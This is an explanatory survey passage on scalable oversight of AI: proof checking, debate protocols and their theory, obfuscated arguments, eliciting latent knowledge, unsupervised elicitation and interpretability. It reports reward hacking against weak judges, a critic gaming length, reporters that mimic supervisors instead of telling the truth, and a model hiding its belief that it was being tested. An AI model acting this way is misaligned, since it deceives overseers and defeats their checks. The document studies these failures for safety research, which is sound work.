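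This question arose with the exponential time hypothesis, which concerns formulas whose conditions each involve three true-or-false variables. The hypothesis was that the work needed to find out whether any values satisfy such a formula must grow exponentially with the number of variables. In October 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted it. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) compares the papers with the Lean files. OpenAI's file proves a slightly slower running time than its paper gives, but one still fast enough to refute the hypothesis. Anthropic warns in its documentation that "no machine checks that this file says what the paper says". It used AI models to compare the two, and kept the file containing the statement short so that a person could read it.

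Verification was simpler for the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof released in November 2026 runs to 17 million lines of Lean, but its formal statement was short and already part of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted that statement. The communities used two independent tools to confirm that the new proof established exactly that statement, and certified the result within about a day. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that one of the separately written checking programs went through the whole proof in under 28 minutes. People still had to judge the statement, but they had done so before anyone had a proof.

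Many results have no such check. According to the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), some papers in OpenAI's public collection had no Lean version in early October, and OpenAI warned that some of those could have problems. Writing the Lean version can also take human effort. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* credits OpenAI's system with the arguments and OpenAI's staff with helping to formalise them.

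A supervisor can also be sure that a theorem is true without understanding why. The online listing for *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), Anthropic's refutation of the exponential time hypothesis, gives the level of human understanding as "some parts". People understood Claude's 3SUM argument sooner. Alman and Vassilevska Williams rewrote it so that other researchers could follow it, and *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026) appeared the same month.

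## Debate before a weaker judge

Most work a supervisor wants to check has no equivalent of a proof checker, so someone has to judge it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed helping that judge with two models that have opposite interests. Both models see a question and state an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and the judge, who may know far less than either model, decides which one gave the most true, useful information. Training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser. Recursive critique also asks a judge to assess arguments about arguments, but it doesn't reward one model for defeating another.

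The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, a debater facing a strong opponent does best by telling the truth. The two debaters may choose the same answer, so neither has to defend a false one. After training, a model can answer questions without holding a debate.

Suppose the judge is the supervisor who can multiply but cannot factor, and Alice and Bob are debating whether 8051 is prime. Alice says it is. Bob says it is 83 × 97, the judge checks by multiplying, and Alice loses. If Alice instead says that 8053 is prime, Bob has no factors to show. Without a debate, this supervisor would have to do 24 trial divisions or trust the model. In a debate, Bob's failure to offer factors is some evidence that Alice is right, provided Bob wanted to win and could have found a factor if there were one.

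### What a judge could decide with perfect debaters

Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time program H to work out how far debate could extend what a judge can decide. If H answers a question q by itself, it can decide the questions in the class P. If a model supplies a certificate x, such as Bob's factors, and H only checks it, H can decide the questions in NP.

If an opponent can reply with y, Alice wins when she has a statement that survives every reply:

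∃x ∀y H(q, x, y).

Here ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". Each further turn adds another ∃ or ∀. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, and both sides play perfectly, H can decide every question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can settle with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One such question is who would win a game of Go of limited length with perfect play.

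Counting primes is a simpler example. There are 25 primes below 100, but Alice says there are 26. She must also say how many are below 50 and how many are from 50 to 99. These two counts have to add up to 26, so at least one is wrong. Bob picks a range whose count is wrong, and Alice splits it in the same way. After at most seven splits, they are arguing about a single number, such as 91, which Alice has to call prime. The judge only has to add a few numbers and check that 91 is 7 × 13. A range a billion times as long would take only about 30 more splits.

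The judge sees one path through a huge tree of possible arguments. That path is good evidence about the whole tree only if Bob picked out the wrong count each time, which could take an enormous amount of computation, so the theorem gives the debaters unlimited computing power. It also assumes that H never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues call these results analogies and say that only experiments can show whether debate works with real models and people.

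### Where a transcript gets its information

Let X be everything the judge can see, Y the correct answer, T the transcript of the debate, and D whatever the debaters know that the judge does not. The debaters produce T from X, D and random choices. By the data processing inequality,

I(T;Y|X) ≤ I(D;Y|X).

If the debaters have no extra information, the right-hand side is zero and the transcript adds no mutual information about the answer. The transcript can still add usable information, which measures how much an input improves the best prediction the judge can compute.

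For example, suppose half the numbers in a set are large primes, the other half are products of two large primes, and the judge can't tell which are which. The judge starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about each number. If Bob shows the factors of every product, the judge has no uncertainty left, so the transcript adds 1 bit of usable information and 0 bits of mutual information. If Bob finds the factors only 90% of the time, the judge is about 91% sure that a number is prime when Bob shows no factors. The transcript then adds an average of 0.76 bits of usable information.

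If the debaters have read a document that the judge can't see, the transcript can also carry ordinary information, up to the amount in the document. But the judge needs some way to confirm it, so quotations from the document help only if the debaters can't invent them. Irving and colleagues point out that nobody can usefully debate the result of a coin toss if the coin is never revealed.

A debate in which a document is hidden from the judge tests whether the judge can get facts out of two parties who want to win. Supervising a more capable model requires the judge to follow reasoning it could not have produced. A debate tests this when the debaters have more computation than the judge, but hiding a document is much easier to arrange. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, call hidden information a poor proxy for a difference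 in capability.

The distinction is less clear for pretrained models because what they have memorized also belongs in D. Memory can't add mutual information about an implied fact, such as whether 8051 is prime. But on a question about the history of aviation, a debater with a better memory is in the same position as one with a hidden document.

### Hidden documents and visible problems

In the 2018 proposal's experiment, two programs saw a picture of a handwritten digit and the judge did not. Each program named a digit, and the two took turns revealing single pixels to the judge, a small neural network trained to recognise digits from randomly chosen pixels. The debaters could choose misleading pixels but could not alter them, so each pixel gave the judge real information about the picture.

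Debate helped the judge a great deal, even though the honest debater got credit for a picture only by beating all nine possible lies about it. With six pixels, the honest side won 88.9% of the time when the liar had to name a digit in advance and 74.4% when it did not. Most successful lies passed a digit off as an 8 or a 9, probably because the debaters could reveal only pixels with ink. An honest debater could not show a blank space where an 8 would have a line.

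*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and others, 2024) did something similar with text. The debaters had read a passage that the judge could not see, and debate beat consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that this advantage shrinks when the judge can see the passage, which suggests that some of it came from finding evidence and not from better checking. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton and others, 2024) included mathematics, programming and logic problems that the judge could see in full. On these problems, debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy and did not consistently beat a judge who answered without help.

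In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known developments in science and technology without being given a document. The judge chose between a true statement and a false one before and after reading the debate. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the general topic. The table shows how often the judge was right in this study and in the 2018 one.

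| Judge | What the debaters had that the judge lacked | Without debate | With debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, 6 pixels | The picture | 59.4% | 88.9% |
| Neural network, 4 pixels | The picture | 48.2% | 85.2% |
| People | Knowledge of the topic | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | Possibly greater ability | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Possibly greater ability | 85.3% | 79.0% |

People's accuracy rose to 57.6% after a debate, which is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. It fell slightly, from 51.3% to 48.8%, after they heard from a single model. Training had given the debaters knowledge that the people lacked, much as a hidden document would. The AI judges, however, already knew most of the answers. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell after it read the debate. The debate may have caused the fall, but it could also be chance (p = 0.068).

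Jiang and colleagues used expert-level questions on which two strong models disagreed and at least one was right. After a debate, a weaker judge was right 49.2% of the time, about as often as if it had picked one of the two answers at random. With their alternative, in which the models can change their answers and look for the exact point on which they disagree, the judge's accuracy rose to 62.1%.

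However, when the models agree, the judge in this alternative nearly always accepts their answer. Jiang and colleagues prove that accuracy then depends mostly on the models and little on the judge. They also assume that the models are trying to find the truth, so a dishonest model would undermine the method.

Scoring oversight methods by the judge's accuracy can reward a method that provides no oversight. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) describes a hypothetical method, OpenTrust, in which the judge believes whatever the model says. If the model usually told the truth, this judge would be very accurate without supervising anything. Consultancy is also a weak baseline if the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time. If debate beats it, that may show only that hearing both sides is better than often hearing just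 the wrong one.

They propose measuring how much a method favours honesty:

score difference = log p(true) − log p(false).

Here p(true) is the probability the judge gives to the true answer after a model argues for it, and p(false) is the probability the judge gives to the false answer after a model argues for that one. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logarithms is about 0.29. OpenTrust scores zero because the two probabilities are equal, so arguing for the false answer works as well as arguing for the true one.

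Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried a version of this measure on 100 school mathematics problems. Some of the arguing models had a calculator and the judge did not, which is a simple case of unequal computation. Debate scored highest. Consultancy scored lower than letting the judge answer without hearing any arguments. The researchers take this as a sign that talking to the consultant made the judge easier to manipulate.

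### Debate as a reward for a stronger model

Debate can train a model only if the judge's verdicts are good enough to use as rewards. Elasky and colleagues tested this on problems the judge could see in full. They used 976 programming problems, whose solutions they could check by running hidden tests, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver must infer a rule from examples and apply it to a grid.

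A strong model proposed an answer, and a second copy of the model, acting as critic, agreed or disagreed. Both then argued their case for two rounds, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. In the comparison condition, the judge saw the same answer and the proposer's defence of it, but no critic. The proposer always defended its own answer, so neither copy had to argue for an assigned position.

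The researchers scored the judge with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right answers and recognising wrong ones. If 70% of the answers are right, a judge that accepts everything has an accuracy of 70% but a macro-F1 of 0.41. In the table, the gain is the percentage-point improvement in macro-F1 when there was a critic. The last two columns show how often, in a sample of its correct verdicts, the judge had worked through the problem itself.

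| Task | Debater | Judge | Gain | Checked, no critic | Checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

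Debate helped in the first three pairings, where the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the last two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. The size of the gain also depends on the judge's instructions, and in the first pairing it fell to 7.3 points when they were simpler.

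A better judge gains less from a critic. When the researchers replaced the judge in the first pairing with a model as large as the debaters, the gain fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. This was because the larger judge did much better than the original judge without a critic, but no better than it with one.

In the three successful pairings, the judge accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often. This improvement is useful for training, since rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it. But nearly all the gain came from the critic's opening statement, and the later exchanges made no measurable difference. The experiment therefore supports something closer to a single independent critique than to the long exchanges in Irving and colleagues' theorem. It also measured only the quality of the verdicts and did not train a model on them.

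In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash on difficult competition-style mathematics problems, with and without debate. The judge was the smaller Flash Lite, which was kept fixed. In ordinary training, the model wrote a solution and the judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The model's reward r was the share of favourable votes. In debate training, the same model also played a critic, which attacked the solution before the vote and received a reward of 1 − r. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

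Without a critic, accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while the judge approved more and more solutions. The model was learning to write wrong solutions that the judge would accept, which is a form of reward hacking. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level for many more steps. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so debate recovered about 45% of the difference between training without a critic and training on the correct answers.

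The gain in peak accuracy is small. The stability matters more, because a supervisor without correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop. An even weaker judge was easier to fool, but letting the model reply to the critic made up for this.

Debate could still fail later if models became more persuasive faster than judges became more discerning. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of this by having language models of varying general ability debate and judge questions about common misconceptions. More capable models were better judges but hardly better at winning debates. Results were similar on two other sets of questions, and on a fourth, ability made little difference in either role.

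Engels and colleagues then estimated how well debate would work in a chain, where each model that passes supervision goes on to judge a somewhat stronger one. They calculated a 51.7% chance of success over a gap of 400 Elo points, at which the stronger player wins about ten games in eleven. The chance falls when the models are stronger. The calculation assumes that the debaters oppose each other rather than cooperate to deceive the judge.

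### When the transcript misleads the judge

Usable information can't account for a judge who does worse after reading a debate. It is never negative, because the best predictor in the family can always ignore the transcript. But a real judge uses one particular rule, which may be a bad one. If the rule gives the correct answer a probability r(Y|X,T), then

E[−log₂ r(Y|X,T)] ≥ H_V(Y|X,T),

and nothing in the theory limits how large the left-hand side can be.

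In the earlier example, a number is equally likely to be prime or composite. If Bob always shows the factors of a composite number, the transcript has a full bit of usable information for a judge who checks them by multiplying. Another judge skips this check and gives a 90% probability to the answer of whichever debater sounds more confident. If confidence is unrelated to the truth, this judge is in the same position as the predictor that had to expect two unrelated coins to match. The judge would do better to ignore the transcript and always say 50%.

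This judge could do better by multiplying, and the theory treats the judge as if it did. The gpt-oss judge in Elasky and colleagues' study also had an ability it didn't always use. It could check answers itself and usually did when there was no critic, but it mostly stopped when there was one.

Discussion with other judges can also mislead a judge. Carro and colleagues had small panels discuss a debate before deciding. In panels of identical AI judges, a lone dissenter was more likely to abandon a right answer than to correct a wrong one. The pattern reversed when the judges were different models. Among human judges, weighting votes by confidence worked best, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

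Training makes the problem harder, because usable information is defined for a fixed distribution of transcripts, and that distribution keeps changing as the debaters learn. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, the critic learned to write longer and longer attacks and soon won nearly every debate, because long criticisms persuaded the judge. Favoring long criticisms might be reasonable at first, if they usually come from critics who have found something wrong, but it becomes harmful once the critic writes at length about every solution.

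The best predictor for the new transcripts would ignore length, but the judge was frozen and could not learn to do so. Retraining it would have required correct answers. The researchers instead limited the critic to 150 words. They note that such a limit can stop a critic from explaining a subtle error properly.

### A flaw that neither debater can find

Some debates fail even with the best possible judge. You can often tell easily that a number has factors without finding them. For example, dividing 2^8050 by 8051 leaves a remainder of 2274. If 8051 were prime, the remainder would be 1, so 8051 must have factors, but the remainder gives no obvious hint of what they are. More reliable tests of this kind work quickly even on numbers too long for anyone to factor.

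Suppose Alice claims that such a number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. She divides the possible divisors up to the square root into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob has run the test and knows that one of the ten claims is false, but not which one. If he guesses, he has one chance in ten of choosing the right range. Alice then divides that range into ten, and he has to guess again. After six rounds, the chance that he has chosen the right range every time is one in a million.

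This is the obfuscated arguments problem, which Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described in 2020. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues use factoring to explain it and say it arose naturally in earlier experiments. Alice doesn't need to know the factors either, because she only has to break an easy question into hard ones.

If the number really were prime, an honest Alice could make the same ten claims and Bob would again be unable to refute any of them. The two transcripts would look alike to any judge with limited computation, so the transcript has almost no usable information. This case differs from the one where the judge was misled by confidence, because better judging would not help here.

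The PSPACE theorem avoids the problem by letting Bob do any amount of computation, including factoring the number. In this case Bob might also be able to teach the judge the test with the remainder. In other cases, the judge may not be able to check the evidence that convinces Bob a claim is false.

### Writing out every step

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids obfuscation by requiring Alice to write out her whole argument up front. Bob then points to one step that he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

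For 8053, Alice would list all 24 trial divisions with their remainders, such as 8053 = 83 × 97 + 2. Bob can check every line, and the judge does at most one multiplication. If Alice tried this with 8051, she would have to give a false remainder for 83, and Bob would find it. With a 600-digit number, the list would be too long to write, so she could not use this argument to defend a false claim.

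The theorem for the simplest case shows that if the full argument takes T steps, an honest debater can win with work roughly proportional to T log T, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of steps a human has to judge stays fixed however long the argument is.

The theorem depends on strong assumptions. The complete argument must be short enough for the debaters to write, and a person with enough time must be able to check all of it. The debaters must also be able to predict very accurately what people would say about each step. The theorem treats human judgement as the standard of correctness, so it offers no protection against a mistake that people would consistently make.

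Another version of the theorem allows human judgement to be random. In an example from the paper, a model reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn and must exclude badly designed studies. Alice might say that 75% of people would find one study flawed. If Bob objects, human raters judge that study, and Alice wins if the share who call it flawed is close enough to 75%.

Small errors in many such estimates could add up, so the theorem also limits how sensitive the conclusion can be. If no single judgement's probability changes by more than ε, the probability of the final answer must change by no more than Kε. The number of human judgements then grows with K² and does not depend on the length of the argument. But even when K is 1, the judge in the protocol as the paper states it needs about 20 million samples of human opinion on one disputed step. The version of the proof that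 the researchers checked in Lean uses different constants.

*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies protocols with similar aims that use a single model and no opponent.

### Putting odds on each claim

Writing out every step gives up the main advantage of the original proposal, that a short debate could stand for an argument far too long to write. The 2025 paper on prover-estimator debate tries to keep that advantage by changing Bob's task. Alice, the prover, still splits her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, now only has to say how likely each claim is to be true, instead of naming the false one. Alice then picks a claim and says whether his estimate for it is too high or too low. If she is right, she earns a reward that grows with the size of his error. They continue with that claim, and in the last round a human judgement replaces Bob's estimates.

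Suppose Alice makes ten claims, one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob can tell which. Bob gives each claim a 90% chance of being true and adds that they can't all be true, so her conclusion fails. Alice then has to find an estimate that is badly wrong. She will probably pick a true claim, for which 90% is only 10 points too low. If she obfuscates again in the next round, Bob will be off by about 1 point. She gains little, and Bob doesn't have to find a factor.

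An honest Alice has a harder time than before, because Bob can cast doubt on a good argument by being slightly pessimistic about every part of it. The theorem therefore requires her argument to be stable, meaning that if each smaller claim is changed from its true value with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, where ρ is a fixed number.

If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, a quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the conclusion that most studies find it works, so ρ is 4. A proof in which all q steps must hold is much more fragile because one error ruins it, so its ρ is q.

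Stability also determines how many debates training needs. In the original kind of debate, if Bob guesses among q claims in each of d rounds, he catches a lie about once in q^d debates. In the new protocol, the number of debates needed for a useful signal grows with ρ^d. For example, if a majority of three claims decides each question and all three are true, ρ is 1.5. Over ten rounds, ignoring constant factors, that means about 58 debates instead of 59,049. If all three claims had to hold, ρ would be 3 and the new protocol would not reduce the number of debates.

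Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that this protocol guarantees an honest prover at least a certain average reward against any estimator, provided the prover has a stable argument and can answer every smaller question that might come up in it. They also prove that, for any prover, some estimator can keep the average reward for lying small while using only moderately more computation than the prover. This second result holds even if the prover's argument is unstable or obfuscated, so a true claim with no stable argument will lose. An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong. The July 2026 revision corrects this.

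The estimator's extra work includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q claims, because it has to go through every combination of true and false claims. The factor is 512 for three claims but about a billion for ten, so each argument must split into only a few parts at a time.

The proof that a good estimator exists doesn't provide a practical way to find one. It builds the estimator by repeatedly correcting its probabilities against the true answers, which would take exponential computation to obtain. Training would have to find such an estimator without those answers, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave that to future experiments. They suggest that debaters could use machine-checked proofs for mathematical claims, whose arguments are rarely stable, and keep this kind of debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

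## Honest reporting and human goals: what the supervisor must still supply

Debate rewards a model for convincing a judge, and training on labels rewards it for matching a supervisor. A model can earn either reward by reporting what it has worked out or by predicting what the judge or supervisor would conclude. Both strategies produce the same answers when the judge or supervisor is right.

Suppose a supervisor tests whether a number is prime by dividing it only by smaller primes up to 79. This gives the right answer for every number below 6,889, which is 83 × 83. Two models that can easily factor numbers of this size train on the supervisor's labels for that range. One, the honest model, reports whether it found any factors. The other, the imitator, reports what the supervisor's divisions would show, regardless of the factors it found. Both match every training label, but when the supervisor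 asks about 8,051, which is 83 × 97, the honest model answers that it is not prime and the imitator answers that it is.

### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this problem with the example of an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor takes a camera's view of the vault and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People watch the predicted video and approve the actions if the diamond still seems to be there.

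Some sequences of actions are too complicated for people to follow. One of them might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look fine. But a predictor that correctly predicts what a tampered camera will show must somehow have taken the tampering into account. It therefore has the information people need, and the problem is to extract it.

An obvious approach is to train a second part of the network, the reporter, to answer questions using the predictor's internal calculations. People can supply the answers for simple cases where they are sure what happened. Christiano and colleagues compare two reporters that this training might produce. The direct translator converts the predictor's picture of the world into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at each point in space, for example, the translator finds the diamond's coordinates and checks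 whether they are inside the vault. The human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted video to work out what a person who saw them would believe. When a fake fools the camera, the translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the simulator answers that it is safe.

### Labels that carry no information

Let R be the reporter that training has produced, and let D be all the questions that people can answer correctly, with their labels and the reporter's answers. D looks the same whether R is the translator or the simulator, so I(R;D) = 0. If Z is the result of any analysis of D, the data processing inequality gives

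I(R;Z) ≤ I(R;D) = 0.

A better statistical test, a longer calculation or a million more labels of the same kind wouldn't help the supervisor learn R, because D doesn't determine R. Computation could make the factors of 8051 usable only because the number already determined them.

Which reporter emerges then depends on what training tends to find. Christiano and colleagues think it plausible that translation is the natural solution, because the predictor has already worked out the facts, but they know of no argument that guarantees it. Mistakes in the labels favour the simulator. If the supervisor in the earlier example had also labelled 6,889, the label would have been wrong, and only the simulator would have matched it. The experiment in which Burns and colleagues added the supervisor's opinion to every prompt is a warning, because the students learned to copy that opinion almost perfectly.

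The supervisor can learn something from harder questions. A reporter that contradicts the supervisor about 8051 is not simulating the supervisor, though it may be wrong. The supervisor can settle that case by multiplying the factors, but there may be no similar check for whether someone has tampered with a camera. A reporter that always agrees with the supervisor could still be a translator, if nobody has tampered with the vault.

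### Labels from people who know more

Christiano and colleagues looked for labels that would distinguish the two reporters. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool an observer, and then label what really happened. A reporter that simulates the observer would get some of these labels wrong. But suppose people know of a hundred software flaws in the camera, and the observer thinks of three and misses the one the operator used. A reporter that simulates a more careful person, who checks all hundred, would match the operator's labels but still miss an attack that relied on undiscovered physics.

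AI assistants could help people learn more of the knowledge the predictor uses. Christiano and colleagues grant, for the sake of argument, that methods such as debate train these assistants perfectly. They still see a gap, because acquiring knowledge by training a predictor may take much less computation than discovering it in a form that people can understand. A model might predict how proteins fold long before assistants built with a similar amount of computation could explain why, which would leave people ignorant of some of the knowledge the predictor uses.

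A more speculative strategy is to search directly for the changes to people's picture of the world that would most improve their predictions. The best picture might contain no diamonds or robbers, only unfamiliar quantities, and people would not know how to tell from those whether the diamond was in the room.

These conclusions come from a deliberate search for the worst case. One researcher proposes a training strategy, and another tries to describe a world in which it fails. They reject the strategy if such a world is conceivable, even if it is unlikely. This method shows that these labels don't guarantee honest reporting, but it doesn't show how often real training produces a human simulator.

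### Judging answers by whether they fit together

If the supervisor's labels can't settle the question, the relations between the model's own answers might. In 2022, Collin Burns and three colleagues published contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method that trains a simple classifier to read a model's internal activity without labels. The classifier is trained to give a statement and its opposite probabilities that add up to 1, and to be confident about which is true.

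With 100 pairs of opposite statements, there are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to call one statement in each pair true, and all of them are consistent. A simple classifier can't express most of these, but it can still go wrong if it finds a prominent feature other than truth. One such feature is whether a typical person believes the statement, since few people believe both a statement and its opposite. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues argued in 2023 that methods of this kind often fail to find knowledge because many other features also satisfy the consistency conditions.

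Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, added a stronger requirement. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), looks for a set of labels in which the pretrained model can predict each label from all the others. It maximizes

α Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions,

where xᵢ is a question, yᵢ is its proposed label, P is the probability that the model gives to that label, and α sets the balance between the two terms. Contradictions are simple, such as calling two different answers to one sum correct. Without this second term, the method could score well by giving every example the same label.

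Trying every set of labels would take far too long, so ICM starts with a few examples labelled at random, typically eight. It then picks another example, gives it the label the model rates most probable given the others, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises, and sometimes if it falls, though less often as the search goes on. Finally, the model trains on the labels.

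Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with claims about which of two actions is more harmless. The claim "honesty is more harmless than lying" can consistently be labelled true or false, as long as the reverse claim gets the opposite label. But a model trained on a lot of human writing assigns a much higher probability to that claim and "writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests" both being true than to both being false. The choice between these equally consistent labellings therefore comes from the model's earlier training.

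The table shows accuracy on new examples. The Llama models behind these results had gone through pretraining only.

| Task | Trained on ICM's labels | Trained on supplied labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking school mathematics | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) | 67.0% |
| Recognising common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) | 63.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless answer | 68.0% | 65.5% (one person's label per example) | 53.0% |
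| Telling which of two blog posts a man wrote | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct labels) | – |

Even the weak CCS results are slightly inflated. CCS can't tell which of its two groups of statements is the true one, so Wen and colleagues scored it both ways and reported the higher score. They also used the network layer where CCS did best on each task.

The results on blog posts and misconceptions are the most relevant to human simulators. Five people who judged the blog posts were right only about 60% of the time, so a reporter that simulated them would have scored about 60% too. A reporter that simulated the average person would have endorsed many of the misconceptions. In both cases ICM found something closer to the truth. But an expert could have recognized the misconceptions, so that result doesn't rule out a simulation of a well-informed person. These tasks don't test the harder case, in which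 no human knows the answer.

Wen and colleagues also tested ICM on a preference they had made up, that any poem that mentioned the sun was better than one that didn't. They told the model only to judge which poem was better, and ICM did no better than chance. Nothing in the model's training determined which preference the researchers would choose.

In another test, Wen and colleagues replaced ICM's labels with equally accurate ones whose errors were random, and the results were worse. They suspect that ICM's labels agree better with the model's understanding of the task. If so, the remaining errors probably fit that understanding too, and making the labels more coherent would not remove them. The researchers also could not check whether the Llama models had seen the test questions in pretraining.

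*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why such methods work, covering debate as well as ICM. Coherence is the joint likelihood that the pretrained model gives to a whole set of behaviours, so the most coherent set is also the one with the shortest description for that model. The paper argues that coherence is the best practical guide to which set is right because the model was pretrained on a huge sample of data. When a translator and a simulator both fit the labels, maximizing coherence will select the simulator if its answers are more probable under the pretrained model.

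### Reading the model's internal activity

The two reporters give the same answers to easy questions but calculate them differently. Someone who can observe the network's internal activity, A, therefore has a second source of evidence:

I(R;D,A) = I(R;D) + I(R;A|D) = I(R;A|D).

If the translator and simulator are equally likely at first, this can be as much as 1 bit, which is enough to tell them apart. A complete account of how the network works would provide that bit. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed at such an account, but Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that over the past year the team has moved towards work that can help with safety within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change in 2025, which it described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

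*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer tool that turns a model's internal activity into text. The method starts with two copies of the model under study. One receives a list of numbers recorded inside the model and writes a description of it. The other receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the numbers. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction, so it needs no labels from a supervisor. While checking Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the researchers used the tool to find cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. This is the kind of latent knowledge Christiano and colleagues had in mind, although it concerns the model's own situation.

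However, a false description would earn as much reward as a true one if the second copy could reconstruct the numbers from it equally well. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their main findings with other methods, and their measurements suggest that the descriptions became more informative during training.

This kind of evidence is becoming more important because models' written reasoning may reveal less. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. But according to Lindsey's December 2026 update, Anthropic does not yet consider its tools for reading internal activity reliable enough to be the main line of defence. For now, these tools can catch some problems that people would miss by reading only what the model writes. The UK's AI Security Institute is similarly cautious about monitoring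 in general. Its *Technical primer* (2026) describes many of the techniques as new and their effectiveness and limits as poorly understood.

Finding signs of misalignment is also more informative than finding none. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who is optimistic about using interpretability to demonstrate that a model is misaligned but adds that "failure to do so tells us little".

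Suppose a tool detects half of all human simulators and never raises a false alarm. If a supervisor starts out thinking that the two kinds of reporter are equally likely, an alarm proves that the model is a simulator, but the absence of an alarm only lowers the probability from 1/2 to 1/3. The supervisor also needs to know the tool's detection rate, which somebody has to measure on models already known to be simulators. Researchers can train such models on purpose, but the tool may work less well on a simulator that arose by accident.

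### How much feedback can convey about a goal

Even a perfectly honest reporter can't tell people what they want, so people have to supply that information themselves. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) uses the data processing inequality to bound how well a model can learn it. A person with goal U forms a judgement H about the case at hand and expresses it as feedback Y. These form the chain U → H → Y, so the feedback can't carry more information about the goal than the judgement does. Cao treats each link as having a limited capacity, and C denotes the smaller of the two, in bits.

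Suppose there are M possible goals, all equally likely, and the model guesses one from the feedback. The uncertainty starts at log₂ M bits, and after the feedback at least log₂ M − C bits remain. Let p be the probability that the guess is wrong. Someone who knew the guess could identify the true goal by learning whether the guess was right, which takes at most 1 bit, and, if it was wrong, which goal was right, which takes at most log₂ M bits. The second piece of information is needed only a fraction p of the time, so

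log₂ M − C ≤ 1 + p log₂ M.

Rearranging gives Fano's inequality in the form that Cao uses:

p ≥ 1 − (C + 1)/log₂ M.

With 1,024 possible goals and 3 bits of capacity, the error is at least 1 − 4/10, or 60%. Cao's general version multiplies this bound by the smallest possible loss from acting on the wrong goal.

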